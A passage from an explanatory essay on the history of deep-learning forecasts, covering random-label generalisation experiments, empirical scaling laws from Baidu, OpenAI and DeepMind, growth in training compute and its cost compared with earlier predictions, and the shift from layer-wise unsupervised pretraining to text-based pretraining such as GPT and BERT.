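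The networks did so with little trouble. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images, for networks trained without regularisation. Guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | New images, true labels | Training images, random labels | New images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
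| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

On ImageNet, a larger Inception network memorised 95% of more than a million random labels, and training took only slightly longer than it did with the true labels.

In the first row, the same network, trained the same way, classified about 86% of new images correctly after learning from true labels and did no better than chance after learning from random ones. Since the network could fit arbitrary labels, the theoretical penalty for its capacity was as large as possible in both cases, and the theory could not explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Regularisation did not explain the difference either. Adding weight decay and randomly cropping the training images raised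 the small Inception network's accuracy with true labels only from about 86% to 89%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation was "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" to keep the error on new examples low.

Some researchers suspected that part of the answer lay in training itself. In simple linear models, adjusting the weights in small steps leads to a solution with small weights even without an explicit penalty on large ones, and something similar might happen in deep networks. There is still no full explanation, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that networks can fit anything and yet do well on new examples. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) adds that the theoretical limits on error were worse than uninformative, because they often changed in the opposite direction from measured errors.

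The experiment removed a reason to think that large networks must fail, but it did not show that larger ones would do better. The four networks in the table are similar in size, yet their accuracy on new images ranges from 50% to 86%. A reader in 2016 could fairly have concluded that size did no harm and that accuracy depended on good design.

### A training set of 300 million images

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of data directly, using an internal Google collection of 300 million images, about 250 times as many as in the ImageNet contest. An algorithm had labelled the images from web pages and users' behaviour, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. Training one network for only four passes through the collection took two months on 50 GPUs.

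Accuracy rose on every task tested, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. A network trained on this data and then adjusted on ImageNet's own images classified 79.2% of the contest's validation images correctly on the first guess, compared with 77.5% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. On a standard test of finding objects within images, the score rose from 34.3 to 37.4.

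These results could support either optimism or scepticism. The gains had not levelled off after 300 million images, even with bad labels and incomplete training, but 250 times the data had raised ImageNet accuracy by less than two percentage points. Sun and colleagues were optimistic and hoped their results would persuade others to build larger datasets.

In an earlier study, performance had stopped improving with 100 million images. Sun and colleagues thought this was mainly because the networks used, AlexNet and another older one, were too small to benefit. Their own results supported this, since the extra data improved object detection by 3 points in a 152-layer network but by 1.9 in a 50-layer one. A researcher who enlarged only the dataset would thus see the returns fade and might blame the data. Someone who enlarged only the network could likewise see fading returns and blame the network.

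### Error curves that researchers could predict

The idea of measuring how error falls with more data and extrapolating the curve was much older. In 1993, *Learning Curves*, by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs, described a way to decide whether a new network was worth three weeks of training. They trained a modified version of LeCun's digit-reading network on up to 12,000 examples and fitted a curve to the errors. The curve predicted that with all 60,000 examples the new network would make fewer than half as many errors as the old one. After the full training, the measured error was close to the prediction.

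Few researchers followed this up at scale until December 2017, when a team at the Chinese company Baidu published the results of experiments that had taken about 50 years of GPU time. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each they took one or more of the best existing designs and cut the training data into portions, each about twice as large as the one before. They then searched for the network size that worked best with each portion and measured its error on separate data. The errors followed a power law:

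error = a·m^b + c

- m is the amount of training data, such as the number of images or words.
- a is a constant that sets the height of the curve. It depends on the task and the design of the network.
- b is the exponent, a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls as data grows.
- c is the error that remains however much data one adds, either because the network has run out of capacity or because the task is partly unpredictable.

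If c is small enough to ignore, multiplying the data by k multiplies the error by k^b, so halving the error takes 2^(−1/b) times as much data. That is about 7 times as much if b = −0.35 and about 20,000 times as much if b = −0.07. Both exponents lie within the range that Hestness and colleagues found. Earlier theory had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1, for which four times or twice the data would be enough.

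The table gives their measured exponents, with the amount of data each implies for halving the error.

| Task | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

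The curves also showed how new designs compared with more data. Two different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent for predicting words. Doubling the number of layers in one of them made its results about 1.5% worse without changing the slope. For predicting characters, a better training procedure lowered the error by about 5% at every amount of data. With an exponent of −0.094, about 1.7 times as much data would give the same improvement. By this measure, many clever ideas helped less than doubling the dataset, a surprising result for a field that gave most of its credit to ideas. However, the result covered only the designs that the Baidu team tested, and the team left open whether some other technique could make the curve steeper.

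For speech recognition, the team also trained networks of fixed size on increasing amounts of data. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million stopped after about 860 hours. One with 87 million stayed close to the trend for much longer. This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation of the earlier plateau and suggests that some of the limits researchers had seen in their own work came from using small networks.

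### The same law as promise and as warning

Hestness and colleagues wrote that in many real applications, enlarging the data and the networks would probably improve accuracy by a predictable amount. This appeals to organisations with money to spend, because they can estimate in advance how much buying more data and processors will help. They can't plan around new designs in the same way, since a design might fail and nobody knows when the next good one will come.

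"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" also said that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy". Under a power law with a small exponent, returns diminish severely, because each further improvement of the same proportion requires multiplying the data by the same large factor. A researcher who read in 2017 that halving the error would take about 36,000 times as much data could reasonably have decided that language was the worst place to rely on scale.

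That conclusion turned out to be wrong, partly because predicting the next word needs no human labels. The task with the worst exponent therefore had by far the most data available, and within five years laboratories were training on thousands of times as much text as the Baidu team had used for its word models.

The other reason is that "halving the error" means something different for language. In image classification the error is the share of wrong answers, whereas in language modelling it is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If a model typically gives the right word a probability of 1 in 100, its loss is ln(100), or 4.6. Halving the loss to 2.3 would mean giving the right word a probability of 1 in 10, which is ten times as high. With b = −0.07, ten times the data lowers the loss by only 15%, but that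 raises the typical probability from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50.

Even a researcher who read the curves correctly could not have used them to predict which abilities a network would have at a given loss. The loss is an average over all the words in a text, and most of those words are easy to predict or depend on ordinary facts and grammar. Very few depend on adding two three-digit numbers, so a model could learn to do this with hardly any visible effect on the average. In December 2017 a researcher could have extrapolated the loss of a network trained on a thousand times as much text and still had no idea whether it would write a passable history essay. The milestones in the 2016 survey were about abilities, and no published curve connected these to loss.

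### How opinion changed

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), published by OpenAI in January 2020, was the next large step. The researchers trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that represent individual words and their positions. The loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, provided that the other two were not limiting the model. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network made little difference, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. The researchers saw no sign that the trends were ending.

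Kaplan and colleagues noted the diminishing returns and wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks. But they also suggested that smooth improvement in the loss might hide large changes in ability, just as you can't tell from an economy's steady growth which technologies are behind it.

OpenAI tested this within months. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and compared it with a series of smaller models starting at 125 million. They wanted to know whether a model could pick up a task from instructions or a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, without examples and 71.2% with them. It could also unscramble words and do three-digit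 arithmetic, but it was weak at some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

Average accuracy over 42 tests rose steadily with model size, and it rose faster when the model saw examples. GPT-2, a similar model less than a hundredth of the size, had mostly lacked this ability to learn a task from a few examples, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers who discussed GPT-3 at a workshop found it remarkable that such abilities could come merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

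Others took longer to change their minds. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay from 2022, recalls that people were at first disappointed by the GPT-3 paper because the test scores were modest for so large a model. Half a year later, after people had tried the model, researchers were claiming to have predicted the result. By 2022 many thought it too obvious to be interesting, although the essay also says that most deep learning researchers still disliked or ignored scaling, which remained a minority approach. The essay's writer was an early enthusiast for scaling and had an interest in remembering the opposition as foolish. But the workshop participants' surprise was recorded at the time, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone had expected the result.

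The enthusiasts, too, made a substantial mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. With ten times the computation, they recommended making the model about five times larger and only doubling the data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested this advice by training more than 400 models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported that the model and the data should instead grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each. The team then trained Chinchilla using the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

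Their rule of thumb is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the error to how Kaplan and colleagues made their forecast. They extrapolated from the early part of training runs, before the models had finished learning, and this made large models trained briefly look better than they were. Scaling did work as Kaplan and colleagues had forecast, but for two years laboratories built models far too large for their data.

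The correction also weakened a prediction of when scaling would end. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their laws contradicted each other at very large sizes. If data grew as slowly as they advised, models would eventually have too little of it to reach the loss that the law for computation predicted. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. But the contradiction arose from the slow growth of data, so once laboratories increased data as fast as parameters, there was little reason left to expect a limit at that point.

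### Whether scaling is ending

The dispute revived when very large new models seemed to improve less than their makers had hoped. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites anonymous staff who told reporters that OpenAI's next model, Orion, was about as good as GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. This is weak evidence on its own, since a model that matches its predecessor so early may finish well ahead. But the article also reports that, more widely, adding data and computation brought smaller gains than expected.

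During 2025 companies mostly held back from building much larger models. Transformer, a publication about AI, attributes this partly to limited computing capacity and partly to a better alternative. Companies could train existing models further in step-by-step reasoning, which for a while produced comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, argued that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up". On this account, the pause is not evidence that making models larger had stopped improving them.

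Google's Gemini 3, released late in 2025, supports McGrew's view. Oriol Vinyals, who had worked on both the random-label experiments and Chinchilla, credited its large gains to better pretraining and better training afterwards, and said he saw no limit ahead. But he was describing his own employer's product, and "better" pretraining may mean improved methods as well as greater scale. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, because companies no longer publish the size of their models or how much data they train on. The same problem affects the argument that Anthropic's Claude Mythos models of 2026 prove the value of still larger pretraining runs.

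Some sceptics now accept that the curves may continue but doubt that further scaling is worthwhile. They argue that each tenfold increase in computation brings less practical benefit than the last, perhaps because models have already trained on nearly all the books and the remaining text is of lower quality. Others expect funding to limit growth before the curves flatten. A forum comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that laboratories will train models with 100 to 400 times the computation of the best ones in use, probably between 2029 and 2031, after which funding will mostly level off.

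The strongest claim was that AI progress as a whole would stall once pretraining gave smaller returns. That does not fit what happened in 2026, when AI systems went from exam problems to open questions in mathematics. The narrower claim, that ever larger pretraining runs are becoming a poor use of money, is still open. The success of reasoning training, a new method that laboratories turned to because it was cheaper, gives this claim some support.

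Theory does not yet help much in deciding between the two sides. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derive a scaling law for a toy language model that predicts each word from the one before it. They suggest that power laws may arise because a few words are very common and most are rare, and their predicted curves closely match experiments on real text. But they write that explanations from first principles remain limited even in settings this simple. For now, researchers can find out whether the curve continues for much larger models only by training them.

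## How much computing power researchers expected

Larger networks trained on more data need more computation, so any forecast of what AI will do by 2030 or 2045 includes a guess about how much computation researchers will have by then. Few forecasters stated their guess between 2012 and 2017. LeCun did, and his arithmetic shows how an estimate that was reasonable for computer chips could be badly wrong for AI.

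### LeCun's 30 years

In his 2016 slides for the Collège de France, LeCun estimated that the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, based on about 10^11 neurons, 10^4 synapses (connections) per neuron and about ten signals a second per synapse. He compared this with two processors that cost about $3,000 each and performed 2 × 10^12 and 8 × 10^12 operations a second. He put the gap at a factor of 10,000, then raised it to "probably more like 1 million" because synapses are complicated. He wrote that a factor of a million was 30 years of Moore's law, and gave the date as "2045?".

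Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and people often quote it as a doubling of computing power every 18 months. At the 18-month rate, a millionfold increase takes about 30 years, because a million is almost exactly 20 doublings (2^20 = 1,048,576).

The computation that researchers actually used grew much faster. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the number of operations used to train each of 123 notable systems. The table shows how long a millionfold increase takes at the rates they measured.

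| What grows | Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, as LeCun assumed | 18 months | 30 years |
| Training compute before 2010 | 20 months | 33 years |
| Training compute, 2010–2022 | 6 months | 10 years |
| Training compute of the very largest models, from late 2015 | 10 months | 17 years |

The last row is based on fewer than 20 models, and Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that these models form a separate group. If they do, the computation used in this group grew more slowly but started much higher, because companies had suddenly begun to use 10 to 100 times as much as everyone else.

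LeCun's 30 years and the 10 years in the table measure different things. LeCun compared the speed of one processor with the speed of one brain, so his date of 2045 was really for a single $3,000 machine. Sevilla and colleagues counted all the operations in a training run, and that number also rises when somebody adds processors or runs them for longer. In principle, a million of the faster processors on LeCun's slide could have closed his gap at once. They would have cost about $3 billion and used 500 megawatts of power, and nobody in 2016 knew how to train one network on so many chips.

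A fairer comparison is between a whole training run and a whole childhood, which Carey (2018) made in *Interpreting AI compute trends* for AI Impacts. His middle estimate for the brain was 10^18 operations a second, the same as LeCun's count after the extra factor of 100. At that speed, a brain would perform about 7 million petaflop/s-days of computation in 18 years. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day.) Training AlexNet took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days, and training AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself Go, took about 1,860.

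The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train its 2025 model Grok 4. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the chips ran at between a third and a half of that speed, which is typical, the total was 3 to 5 million petaflop/s-days. By this measure, the gap had nearly closed by 2025, 20 years before LeCun's date.

However, LeCun did not predict human-level machines for 2045. He warned that Moore's law might not last that long, and recent price trends support him. Carey cites figures in which the cost of a given amount of computation fell tenfold only every 12 years, so a millionfold fall would take 72 years. LeCun also listed four missing pieces "besides computation", including good methods for unsupervised learning. He was right that matching the brain's computing power would not be enough to produce human-level intelligence,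 since Grok 4 is not much like an 18-year-old person.

### Where the growth came from

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of training compute that became well known. Its calculations, in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, make it possible to separate the causes of the growth in compute. The table compares AlexNet with Xception, a Google image network from 2016. The totals assume that the chips for both networks ran at a third of their rated speed.

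| | AlexNet | Xception | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 60 | 30 times |
| Trillion operations a second per chip | 1.58 | 8.5 | 5.4 times |
| Days of training | 5.5 | 30 | 5.5 times |
| Total, in petaflop/s-days | 0.006 | 5 | almost 900 times |

Chip speed was the easiest part to foresee. It doubled about every 20 months between these two networks, close to what LeCun assumed. But only about a quarter of the doublings in computing power came from faster chips, and half came from using more chips.

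By 2015, researchers could also see that the number of chips used for training was rising. In his slides, LeCun mentions a vision system that his group at Facebook trained on 32 GPUs, using a method he had helped develop for dividing the work. It was much less clear how far the number of chips could usefully rise. Researchers usually gave each chip a share of every batch of examples, and OpenAI reports that diminishing returns from this approach limited the value of larger runs until about 2016. Then researchers learned to train with huge batches, and companies built specialised chips with faster connections between them.

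Longer training runs were also predictable, since the AlexNet team had said that their network was limited partly by how long they were willing to wait for it to train. According to Epoch AI, training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in computation since 2018. Runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate for long. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense, and expects the largest models to reach that length around 2027.

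The hardest part to foresee was how much money companies would spend on chips and computing time. They could afford far more than they were spending. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of about $20 billion a year by 2018, while OpenAI thought that the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars. Whether companies would want to spend more depended on results that did not exist in 2015. LeCun's slides describe progress in AI as a scientific question, "not a technological challenge", and predict that most good ideas will come from universities. Someone who believes this has little reason to expect a company to buy a thousand times as many chips. The power laws that Baidu published at the end of 2017 later gave companies a better reason to buy that many.

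### A trend too fast to last

By 2018 some insiders expected too much growth. Amodei and Hernandez found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law would have produced a 12-fold increase, according to the original announcement, as quoted by AI Impacts. Amodei and Hernandez thought no one should be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told a US congressional committee that the company expected it to continue for five more years with existing kinds of hardware.

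Carey replied that nobody could afford this for long. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, at about $10 million. The computation used in the largest runs was growing about tenfold a year and getting cheaper much more slowly, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Within about four years, it would reach $20 billion, the whole research budget of one of the biggest technology companies. Within five or six years, it would reach $200 billion, or 1% of the US economy, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Much cheaper specialised chips might delay this by three or four years.

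The trend had already ended. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to GPT-3 in May 2020, the computation used in the largest training run would have grown about 500-fold. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero.

Amodei and Hernandez's measurement was reasonable. Sevilla and colleagues got a similar doubling time, 3.7 months, when they fitted a single line to their own larger collection of systems for the same years. But those years included a one-off jump to very large company projects, beginning with AlphaGo, and fitting a single line made that jump look like part of steady growth. With only 15 systems, Amodei and Hernandez could hardly have distinguished the two.

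Carey was right that the trend had to end. On his figures, a company that kept up with it would have been spending $20 billion on one training run by about 2022. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a study from Epoch AI and Stanford University, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $40 million.

However, even if spending can't grow tenfold a year, it might still double or triple each year. The same study found that the cost of training the largest models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a slightly faster rate, about 2.8-fold a year. Growth like that is affordable for much longer, and it still multiplies spending by several thousand in a decade.

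### Forecasts of cost in 2022

Many forecasters made LeCun's mistake again six years later, when there was much more evidence. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects) how much the computation for the most expensive AI experiment would cost. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' answers with a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Both groups expected a cost of around $100–180 million in 2030, according to Cotra's Planned Obsolescence.

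| Forecast or estimate | Year | Cost of the most expensive run |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2024 | $35 million |
| Both groups, 2022 | 2030 | $100–180 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2050 | About $300 million |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2025 | $1 billion |
| GPT-4, later estimate | 2023 | $40 million |
| Grok 4, later estimate | 2025 | $490 million |

Hadshar calculated that the superforecasters' medians imply spending would double every 8.4 years, which gives the figure for 2050. Grok 4 cost more than that 25 years early. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, so it had probably already cost more than the 2024 forecast when the tournament closed that October, but outsiders did not know this.

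The estimates of actual costs are rough. Epoch AI calculated the cost of Grok 4 in two ways and got $490 million both times, but both calculations use the same figure for chip-hours, which is based on vague public statements by xAI. The estimates also cover only the final training run, and Epoch AI points out that companies use a lot of computation beforehand on experiments and on models they never release. The tournament's forecasts still look too low, and including these additional costs would make them look even lower.

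Cotra's $1 billion forecast for 2025 seems to have been about double the actual cost. She repeated it on her blog in 2023, writing that the largest run would probably cost more than that by 2025. Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026, about ten times the figure for GPT-4. Even so, Cotra was much closer than the tournament's participants. She had asked what companies could afford and what might persuade them to spend it, while many participants multiplied current costs by a modest amount.

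Some participants based their forecasts on training costs, which seemed to have stayed at about $10 million for several years. That was a fair reading of the published record, in which AlphaGo Zero was an expensive exception. Others expected a shortage of text to keep language models small, or pointed out that technology companies were cutting costs. One team cited Carey's post and noted that the OpenAI trend would have required a $200 billion training run by 2023 or 2024. They were right to reject that trend of tenfold growth a year, but they assumed almost no growth instead, without considering the rates in between.

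According to a reader's comment on Cotra's blog post, specialists in the tournament started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. The discussion made the more accurate group's forecasts less accurate.

Companies have since planned for far larger sums. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that, if current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and 1,000 times the computation of the largest models of 2025. The investment covers chips and data centres that a company can use for many models, so it is not directly comparable with the cost of one training run. But $100 billion is more than 500 times the upper end of what the tournament's groups expected a single run to cost.

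### How much this explains

A wrong assumption about how fast computation will grow can put a predicted date decades too late. GPT-3 took nearly 500,000 times as much computation as AlexNet. Someone who knew this in 2012 but expected the amount to grow at the pace of Moore's law would have predicted GPT-3 for 2040 instead of 2020, because that increase would take 19 doublings, or 28 years.

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave dates that were too late for mathematics and writing but too early for Angry Birds and laundry. They do not seem to have underestimated hardware across the board, since that would have made their dates too late for most tasks. Hardware could still explain part of the pattern, because language and mathematics benefited most from enormous training runs. But the forecasts do not show whether a researcher who gave 2051 for the Putnam competition expected computers to be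 too slow until then or thought that faster computers would not help. Someone with the second belief would have given the same date even after seeing the true figures for training compute.

Cotra's 2020 forecast is a better test because she stated her assumptions about computation separately. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, finds that she was close on both the growth of spending and the falling price of computation. Her date for AI that could transform the economy was nevertheless 2050, about 20 years later than many forecasters now expect. (It has not happened yet, so her date may still turn out better than theirs.)

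The largest error was in algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that achieve the same result with less computation. Cotra expected these to make each unit of computation about 1.3 times as useful every year, but the later estimate is 3 times. For hardware and methods together, she expected a 3.6-fold gain each year, while the measured gain was 10.7-fold. Over five years, the expected gain is about 600-fold and the measured gain about 140,000-fold. Better figures for algorithms alone would have removed roughly three quarters of the yearly error.

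Cotra's estimate came mainly from ImageNet. By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's score with 44 times less computation, and she assumed that progress would be slower on broader tasks. It was faster, apparently because researchers had already found most of the easy ways to reduce computation on a test as old as AlexNet's, while many remained for the newest models. She had warned that she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other.

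Even with a perfect forecast of computation, researchers could not have predicted what AI systems would be able to do with it. The largest training run of 2017 produced a program that played Go, while GPT-3, with only 50% more computation, could handle a wide range of language tasks. The difference came from GPT-3's training text and from the transformer, which Google researchers had first trained in 2017 with about 15 times as much computation as AlexNet.

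## Expectations for learning without labels

The leaders of deep learning predicted for years that unsupervised learning would become more important than training on labelled examples. They were right, and GPT-3 later learned most of what it could do from unlabelled text. But they had mostly looked for unsupervised learning to succeed in images and video. The first method to succeed on a large scale was predicting words in text, which they knew well but seldom discussed as a form of unsupervised learning.

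### Training one layer at a time

Their belief came partly from experience. Before 2006, researchers generally found that networks with many layers learned badly from random starting weights. One reason was that the units in many networks used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is never more than 1/4, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by that slope at every layer. After eight layers, the slopes alone cut the gradient to at most (1/4)^8 of its original size, or about 1/65,000, so the first layers hardly change.

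In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues avoided the problem by training the layers one at a time on unlabelled data. LeCun and colleagues describe the procedure in their 2015 review:

1. Train the first layer so that its outputs contain enough information to reconstruct the input, such as an image.
2. Train a second layer to reconstruct the outputs of the first, and continue in the same way for several layers.
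3. Add a final layer that names the category, and train the whole network on labelled examples with backpropagation.

An autoencoder is the simplest version to describe, though Hinton's group first used a related probabilistic model, the restricted Boltzmann machine. One set of weights turns the input x into a code h, and another turns h back into an estimate x̂. Training reduces the reconstruction error, the sum of (x − x̂)² over all pixels. If the input is a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit and the code has only 500 numbers, the layer can't copy the image, so it does best by using regularities, such as the tendency of pixels along a pen stroke to be dark together. Those regularities also help to tell a 3 from an 8.

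The method worked well for recognising digits and detecting pedestrians, and the record-breaking speech recogniser of 2009 used it too. Researchers were less sure why it worked. It might have given backpropagation a better starting point, or reduced overfitting by favouring weights that described the inputs well. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues compared these explanations in 2010 and found more support for reduced overfitting. When networks had the same error on training examples, the pretrained ones made fewer errors on new examples.

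Within a few years, researchers had found simpler solutions to both problems. The function max(0, z) has a slope of 1 when z is positive, so it doesn't shrink the gradient. Better-scaled starting weights kept signals from fading or exploding as they passed through the layers. Dropout reduced overfitting, and ImageNet provided over a million labels. LeCun and colleagues concluded that pretraining was necessary only for small datasets. Schmidhuber, whose laboratory had won image contests in 2011, objected in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that the move from unsupervised to purely supervised training had already happened once, in the 1990s.

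By 2014, the researchers who had revived deep learning with unsupervised methods had seen supervised training overtake those methods. A researcher who collected more labels could usually get better results than one who invented a better unsupervised method.

### What the leaders expected

Researchers did not give up on unsupervised learning. In his Reddit session of May 2014, LeCun wrote that "everyone agrees that the future is in unsupervised learning", but that few of his colleagues thought they had found a good solution. According to FastML, he attributed the success of supervised training to larger datasets and faster computers, and named pedestrian detection as one of the few tasks where pretraining still helped.

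A year later, Hinton and Bengio joined him in predicting that unsupervised learning would become much more important "in the longer term". They reasoned in the *Nature* review that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, without anyone telling them the name of every object. This is a good reason to think that learning without labels is possible, but it is little help to an engineer trying to build a system that does it.

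Not everyone accepted the usual approach to unsupervised learning. Roland Memisevic of the University of Montreal told RE-WORK, a company that runs AI conferences, about a conversation with Sutskever in spring 2015. Sutskever had questioned the usual practice of training networks to reconstruct their inputs and suggested that the field's whole approach to unsupervised learning might be misguided. Memisevic had disagreed but later thought Sutskever might be right. Memisevic added that the problem might disappear as researchers moved to richer tasks, such as generating language, and reused what the networks had learned. The account is second-hand, but Memisevic gave it before later events showed how good a guess it was.

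LeCun made the best-known case for unsupervised learning, by comparing intelligence to a cake. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) traces the comparison to the NIPS conference of December 2016, where he said: "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning". Supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from occasional rewards, was the cherry. He had in fact used the cake in his Paris lecture that February, where LeCun also gave the numbers behind it:

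| Type of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement (cherry) | An occasional reward | A few bits, for some examples |
| Supervised (icing) | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Unsupervised (cake) | Any part of the input from any other part | Millions of bits |

The argument for unsupervised learning was that setting billions of parameters in a network takes a great deal of information. AlexNet, for example, had 60 million parameters, but its 1.2 million training labels carried about ten bits each, or 12 million bits in total. LeCun thought that labelling enough data for much larger networks would take too much work and that reinforcement learning would take too many trials, so he saw unsupervised learning as the only option left.

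LeCun admitted in his slides that "we don't know how to do unsupervised learning (or even formulate it)", and he said the existing methods did not work very well yet. In September 2016, O'Reilly's *Yann LeCun* summarised his view that significant progress in AI would require breakthroughs in unsupervised or predictive learning, as well as in reasoning, attention and memory.

### Adversarial networks and video

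In an online question session in July 2016, LeCun called adversarial training the most interesting idea in machine learning in ten years, according to KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview*. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed it in 2014. A network called the generator turns random numbers into images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell these images from real photographs. The generator then adjusts its weights to make the discriminator more likely to accept its images as real.

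LeCun valued this partly because the discriminator would need to represent what real images are like in order to detect good fakes, and researchers could then reuse that representation for other tasks. The generated images were also already impressive, and his slides include bedrooms and faces that Alec Radford and two colleagues had generated in 2015.

He hoped that predicting video would teach machines common sense, because a network that could predict the next second of a film would have to represent that objects move separately and still exist when they are out of sight. The difficulty was that the future is uncertain. Suppose a pixel in the next frame is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). If a network predicts the value p, its expected squared error is

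½p² + ½(1 − p)²

If a pixel is equally likely to turn out black (0) or white (1), the expected squared error is 0.5 when the network predicts either black or white, but only 0.25 when it predicts grey (p = 0.5). A network trained to minimize this error therefore learns to predict the average of all the possible futures, which is blurry. LeCun and two colleagues got sharper video frames by adding an adversarial network, but he wrote that a complete solution was still far off.

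A language model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, so it can put 50% on "left" and 50% on "right" without having to predict something halfway between them. There are too many possible video frames to list like this. Even an image of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. A network could instead predict an image one pixel at a time, but a pixel is usually much like its neighbours, so the network can do well at this while learning little about objects.

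### Four steps from film reviews to BERT

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers at Google and OpenAI showed that a network could learn from plain text and then do well on other tasks. The table compares the four main steps.

| System | What it learned to predict | Unlabelled text | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pretrained recurrent networks, 2015 | The next word, or the whole text again | Up to 7.9 million film reviews | Matched or beat the best results on four classification tasks |
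| OpenAI's sentiment neuron, 2017 | The next byte (roughly, the next character) | 82 million product reviews | Best result on a standard test of sentiment |
| OpenAI's GPT, 2018 | The next word or piece of a word | Over 7,000 books | Best results on 9 of 12 tasks |
| Google's BERT, 2018 | Hidden words, and whether one sentence follows another | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | Best results on 11 tasks |

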